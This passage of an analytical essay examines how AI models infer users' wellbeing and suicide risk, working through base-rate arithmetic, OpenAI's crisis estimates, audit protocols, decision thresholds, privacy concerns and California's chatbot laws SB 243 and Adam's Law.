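Experience sampling suits momentary states, which an interview about the past two weeks would blur, but it doesn't remove a person's answering habits. Tieleman and colleagues cite evidence that longer and more frequent questionnaires feel more burdensome and produce more careless answers. A friend doesn't share the nurse's answering habits, so his report is valuable in Campbell and Fiske's table. But if he knows only what the nurse has told him, he is repeating her self-report.

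A forecast about a user can be checked against what the user later does. Low and colleagues used only the opening parts of crisis-counselling conversations to estimate which suicidal people were at high imminent risk, based on 49 known risk factors. A company that runs an ordinary assistant usually doesn't learn what happened after a conversation. Asking users for a delayed judgement, as the browser extension BITE did, provides some of this missing information, and Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring regret and progress towards goals over whole series of conversations. Methods that correct for how people use a scale, such as the then-test and anchoring vignettes, can improve these comparisons but can't replace an outside standard.

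Only an experiment can test the fifth claim, that the assistant's new behaviour does more good than harm. The company should randomly assign the gentler behaviour both among users it has judged to have low wellbeing and among users it hasn't. If the gentler behaviour raises later wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations in both groups, it works, but the inference adds nothing, because the company could be gentler with everybody. The inference is useful only if the benefit is larger among the users judged to have low wellbeing.

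That comparison needs a large sample. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations needs about 3,100 users. Detecting a difference that size between the effects in two equally large groups takes about four times as many, or 12,500. A company with millions of users can run experiments this large on tone and task size. It can't ethically withhold a helpline from people who may be suicidal, so for crisis responses it would have to compare two kinds of help.

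### Base rates

The fourth claim, that enough of the flagged users really are low, depends on how common the condition is. The share of flagged people who have it is the positive predictive value. If p is the base rate, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Slingshot's depression model had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64 against the PHQ-9 threshold. The table applies those two figures to different populations of 1,000 users:

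| Share above the threshold | Users flagged | Correctly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 808 | 736 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 640 | 460 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 416 | 92 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 366 | 9 | 0.03 |

The same model is right about nine flags in ten in the therapy app, but only about two in ten on an assistant where 10% of users are above the threshold. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is above the threshold by 0.92/0.36, or about 2.6. In the therapy app, that changes the odds from 4 to 1 in favour to about 10 to 1 in favour. On the assistant, it changes them from 9 to 1 against to about 3.5 to 1 against.

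The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they probably wouldn't. Most requests to an ordinary assistant are practical, so the model would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of users without depression, which would raise specificity. It would also miss a larger share of users with depression, which would lower sensitivity.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

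Very rare conditions make this problem much harder. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. At 900 million, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people and 0.07% about 630,000.

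OpenAI says in a footnote that a useful system has to accept some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its methods in the post, or say whether it corrected the estimates for errors.

If f is the share of users flagged, the true share with the condition is

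p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users and finds 80% of the conversations it should find. The true share then depends almost entirely on its specificity:

| Specificity | True share of users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 93% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 67% |
| 99.90% | 0.063% | 33% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

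The test in every row is right about more than 99.8% of unaffected users, yet the true number of affected users among 900 million ranges from almost 1.6 million to none. The last row is only a mathematical limit, since some users do write about planning suicide. OpenAI is therefore right to warn that its numbers may change materially, and a year-to-year change in the published figure could come from a small change in the method.

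OpenAI could narrow the range by auditing. If clinicians read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 4 percentage points. Finding missed cases takes much more work. If 3 in every 10,000 unflagged users had said something that should have raised a flag, clinicians would find only about three missed cases by reviewing 10,000 of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that when ChatGPT showed content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would catch more such cases but also raise more false alarms.

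An audit's reliability also depends on how often the auditors agree. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's responses were desirable. That doesn't show how often they would agree on whether a user was suicidal or manic, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for that.

The clinicians' agreement on responses is hard to interpret without knowing how often they approved of them. If each clinician approved of half the responses at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the observed agreement would be roughly 40% to 55% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each approved of 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the observed agreement would be only about 10% to 30% of the way. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". If clinicians agreed at that level about users, their labels would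 contradict each other too often to show that a classifier was very accurate.

### A protocol for testing

A company should begin by comparing its classifier with the cheapest alternative, which is asking. Suppose a single question about mood correlates at 0.60 with a clinician's rating, a classifier correlates at 0.50 with the same rating, and the question and classifier correlate at 0.60 with each other. The share of the variation in clinicians' ratings that the two explain together is

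(0.60² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 39%.

The question alone explains 36% of the variance, so reading every conversation adds 3 percentage points. If the classifier and the question correlated at only 0.30, the classifier would add 11. A classifier that largely duplicates the question is less useful than one that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes. It may still be useful for people who don't answer questions, and the company should test it on them by persuading a random sample to be interviewed.

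The company should then report errors and calibration separately for each group of users. A classifier is calibrated if, among users it gives a 30% chance of being depressed, about 30% are. It can be calibrated overall but wrong for each group. For example, if two equally large groups both receive 30% but their true rates are 20% and 40%, the errors cancel in the total. The company should also oversample small groups, because estimates from few users are imprecise. A sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points when measured on 100 depressed users from a group, and about 25 points when measured on 10.

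A flag for depression can be correct more often in one group than in another, even when its error rates are the same in both. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% in every group, a flag is correct 50% of the time in a group where 10% of people are depressed and 79% of the time where 30% are. When base rates differ, a company generally can't equalise both the error rates and the share of flags that are correct, so it has to decide which matters more for its intended use.

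Test results also go out of date. The company can keep a fixed set of consenting users' conversations and rescore it whenever the classifier changes, to see whether the scores have changed. It also needs fresh interviews, because a new version of the assistant may lead people to reveal different things, and people may learn to write to it differently. If the company claims that its system can detect when someone gets worse, it should interview the same users several times over some months and check that changes in the score follow changes in their condition, which comparing different users can't establish.

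### When to act, ask or abstain

The right threshold depends on what the company will do. If acting on a correct inference does an amount of good B, and acting on a wrong one does an amount of harm C, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the inference is right exceeds

C / (B + C).

A helpline banner is slightly annoying to someone who doesn't need it and might save someone who does. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the company should show the banner whenever the probability that the user needs help exceeds 1%. A message to a relative can do much more harm if the inference is wrong. If the benefit only equals the harm, the company should send the message only when that probability exceeds 50%. The same classifier score can therefore justify the banner but be far too low to justify the message.

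Instead of acting on a flag or ignoring it, the assistant can ask the user follow-up questions. In the population where 10% are above the depression threshold, 416 users are flagged and 92 of them are truly above it. If the questions have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the answers will confirm the flag for about 78 of those 92 and 49 of the other 324. The share who are truly above the threshold is then 62% among confirmed users, up from 22% among all flagged users. The gain will be smaller in practice, because someone who exaggerates in conversation may also exaggerate when asked. The questions also miss about 14 people who are above the threshold, which is a reason to offer the helpline regardless of the answer.

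Abstaining should also be an ordinary result. A week of messages about a tax form contains almost no information about mood, so the system should report mood as unknown. Companies should publish how often a classifier abstains, because a developer can make a classifier look accurate by letting it skip the difficult users.

Users should be able to see an estimate and the reasons for it, and to correct it. A user can check "You mentioned sleeping badly on three days" but not "wellbeing: 4.2". The system should normally accept a correction about a preference, such as short emails. It shouldn't treat a correction about distress as final, because people sometimes deny suicidal thoughts they have. It could record the disagreement and stop adapting its tone, but still respond to any new message about self-harm. Corrections also can't be the only measure of accuracy, since many users will never look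 at their estimates.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature follows parts of this protocol. The contact must accept the role in advance, and before staff review a case, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Staff aim to finish the review in under an hour, and the notification leaves out the conversation. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Human review should remove some false alarms, but OpenAI doesn't say how many in its announcement. Reviewers who see only the conversation can also make the same mistake as the classifier.

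### The case for inferring less

Making a classifier more accurate doesn't remove every objection to using it. An accurate record that a user is depressed exposes more about her than an inaccurate one, and a data breach, court order or change of company policy could reveal it to people she never meant to tell. Companies already pass on some information, as OpenAI does when it notifies the police of conversations that indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Not computing a mood score removes the risk that a company will leak or misuse it.

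Declining to label a user protects them less than it seems to if the company still stores their conversations, because anyone who obtains those conversations can run a classifier later. It still reduces the risk, because a ready-made label is much easier to search, share and build products on than thousands of messages. Deleting old conversations would reduce the risk further.

An assistant can be paternalistic even when its inference is accurate. Suppose the nurse asks for blunt criticism of her application for a day post. The assistant correctly judges that she is low and tells her the application reads well, so she sends a weak one. The assistant has wronged her, because being low doesn't make her unable to take criticism or to decide whether she wants it. She also can't object to a judgement she doesn't know about. Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants to challenge users more,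 accept that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. They also require that users can overrule the assistant, which rules out adjusting replies in secret.

Often the assistant doesn't need to estimate a user's state. If a user writes that she can't face another shift, the assistant can respond to what she wrote and ask what happened, as a good listener would.

Some safety risks don't appear in any single sentence. For example, someone may describe despair on Monday, then ask an apparently ordinary question about medication in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases, which are short factual notes a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately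 from general personalisation.

In OpenAI's internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations, the updates improved safe responses across separate chats by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which suggests that some contained mistakes, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the system writes a summary about someone who was never at risk. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users. Still, they are reasonable evidence that an assistant responds less safely to some people in danger when it keeps no information between chats.

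This reply justifies looking for specific, serious risks and keeping the notes for a short time. It doesn't justify keeping a running score of how happy each user is, or giving gentler job advice to those who score badly, because the benefit is small and unproven while the intrusion affects everyone. For everyday moods, it seems better to respond to what people say, and ask when it matters, than to infer more accurately.

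California has drawn a similar line for children. From July 2027, a 2026 law known as Adam's Law requires companion chatbots that admit under-18s to turn off persistent conversational memory by default. The law's definition of such memory, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), excludes information necessary to ensure the child's safety. The law also bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child unless regulators have approved it as a medical device. Yet it gives operators duties when they judge that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" to themselves, and its definitions don't specify how sure an operator has to be.

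### What California requires

The duty to measure comes from an earlier California law, SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the same definition in the newer law is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker markets it.

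California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has one sentence on measurement: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." It doesn't define "evidence-based", set a minimum sensitivity or specificity, or require operators to test their methods on their own users or publish the errors. An operator could point to a questionnaire backed by decades of research, but that research wouldn't show that a classifier reading chats measures the same thing. On Messick's view, the evidence has to cover the operator's actual method and the purpose it serves.

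Lawyers may also disagree about how broadly the sentence applies. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reads it as part of the rules for the annual reports that operators must file from July 1, 2027, describing how operators should measure suicidal ideation in their protocols. But the statute puts the sentence in its own subdivision with its own "shall", so it reads more naturally as a separate duty.

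Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation, but these reports won't show whether the measurement is any good. The number of referrals could rise because more users were in distress, the service had grown, or the company had lowered its threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular audits by an independent third party and a count of how often operators detected suicidal ideation. The enacted law requires neither. The count would also have been hard to interpret without error rates, but auditors could have requested them.

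Anthropic's published protocol shows how little the term "evidence-based methods" requires. Its section on these methods mentions in-house expertise, outside partners, established frameworks and industry best practice. It says Anthropic regularly evaluates its detection systems, but gives no results. Those systems also look for people seeking help for someone else and for fiction about suicide. That is sensible for deciding when to show a helpline banner, since Anthropic says users' intentions are often "genuinely ambiguous". But a count of banners would include novelists and worried friends, so it couldn't measure suicidal ideation among users.

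Adam's Law doesn't change the sentence on measurement. It brings back independent audits for operators that admit children and requires those operators to describe how they evaluated the harms their chatbots might cause. Operators that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice. These duties concern harm to children and don't explicitly cover the accuracy of suicide detection. Any audit report the Attorney General receives stays confidential. Under SB 243, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a court may have to decide what counts as evidence. The court could reasonably start by asking how many at-risk users the operator's method misses, how many of its flags are wrong, and how the operator knows.
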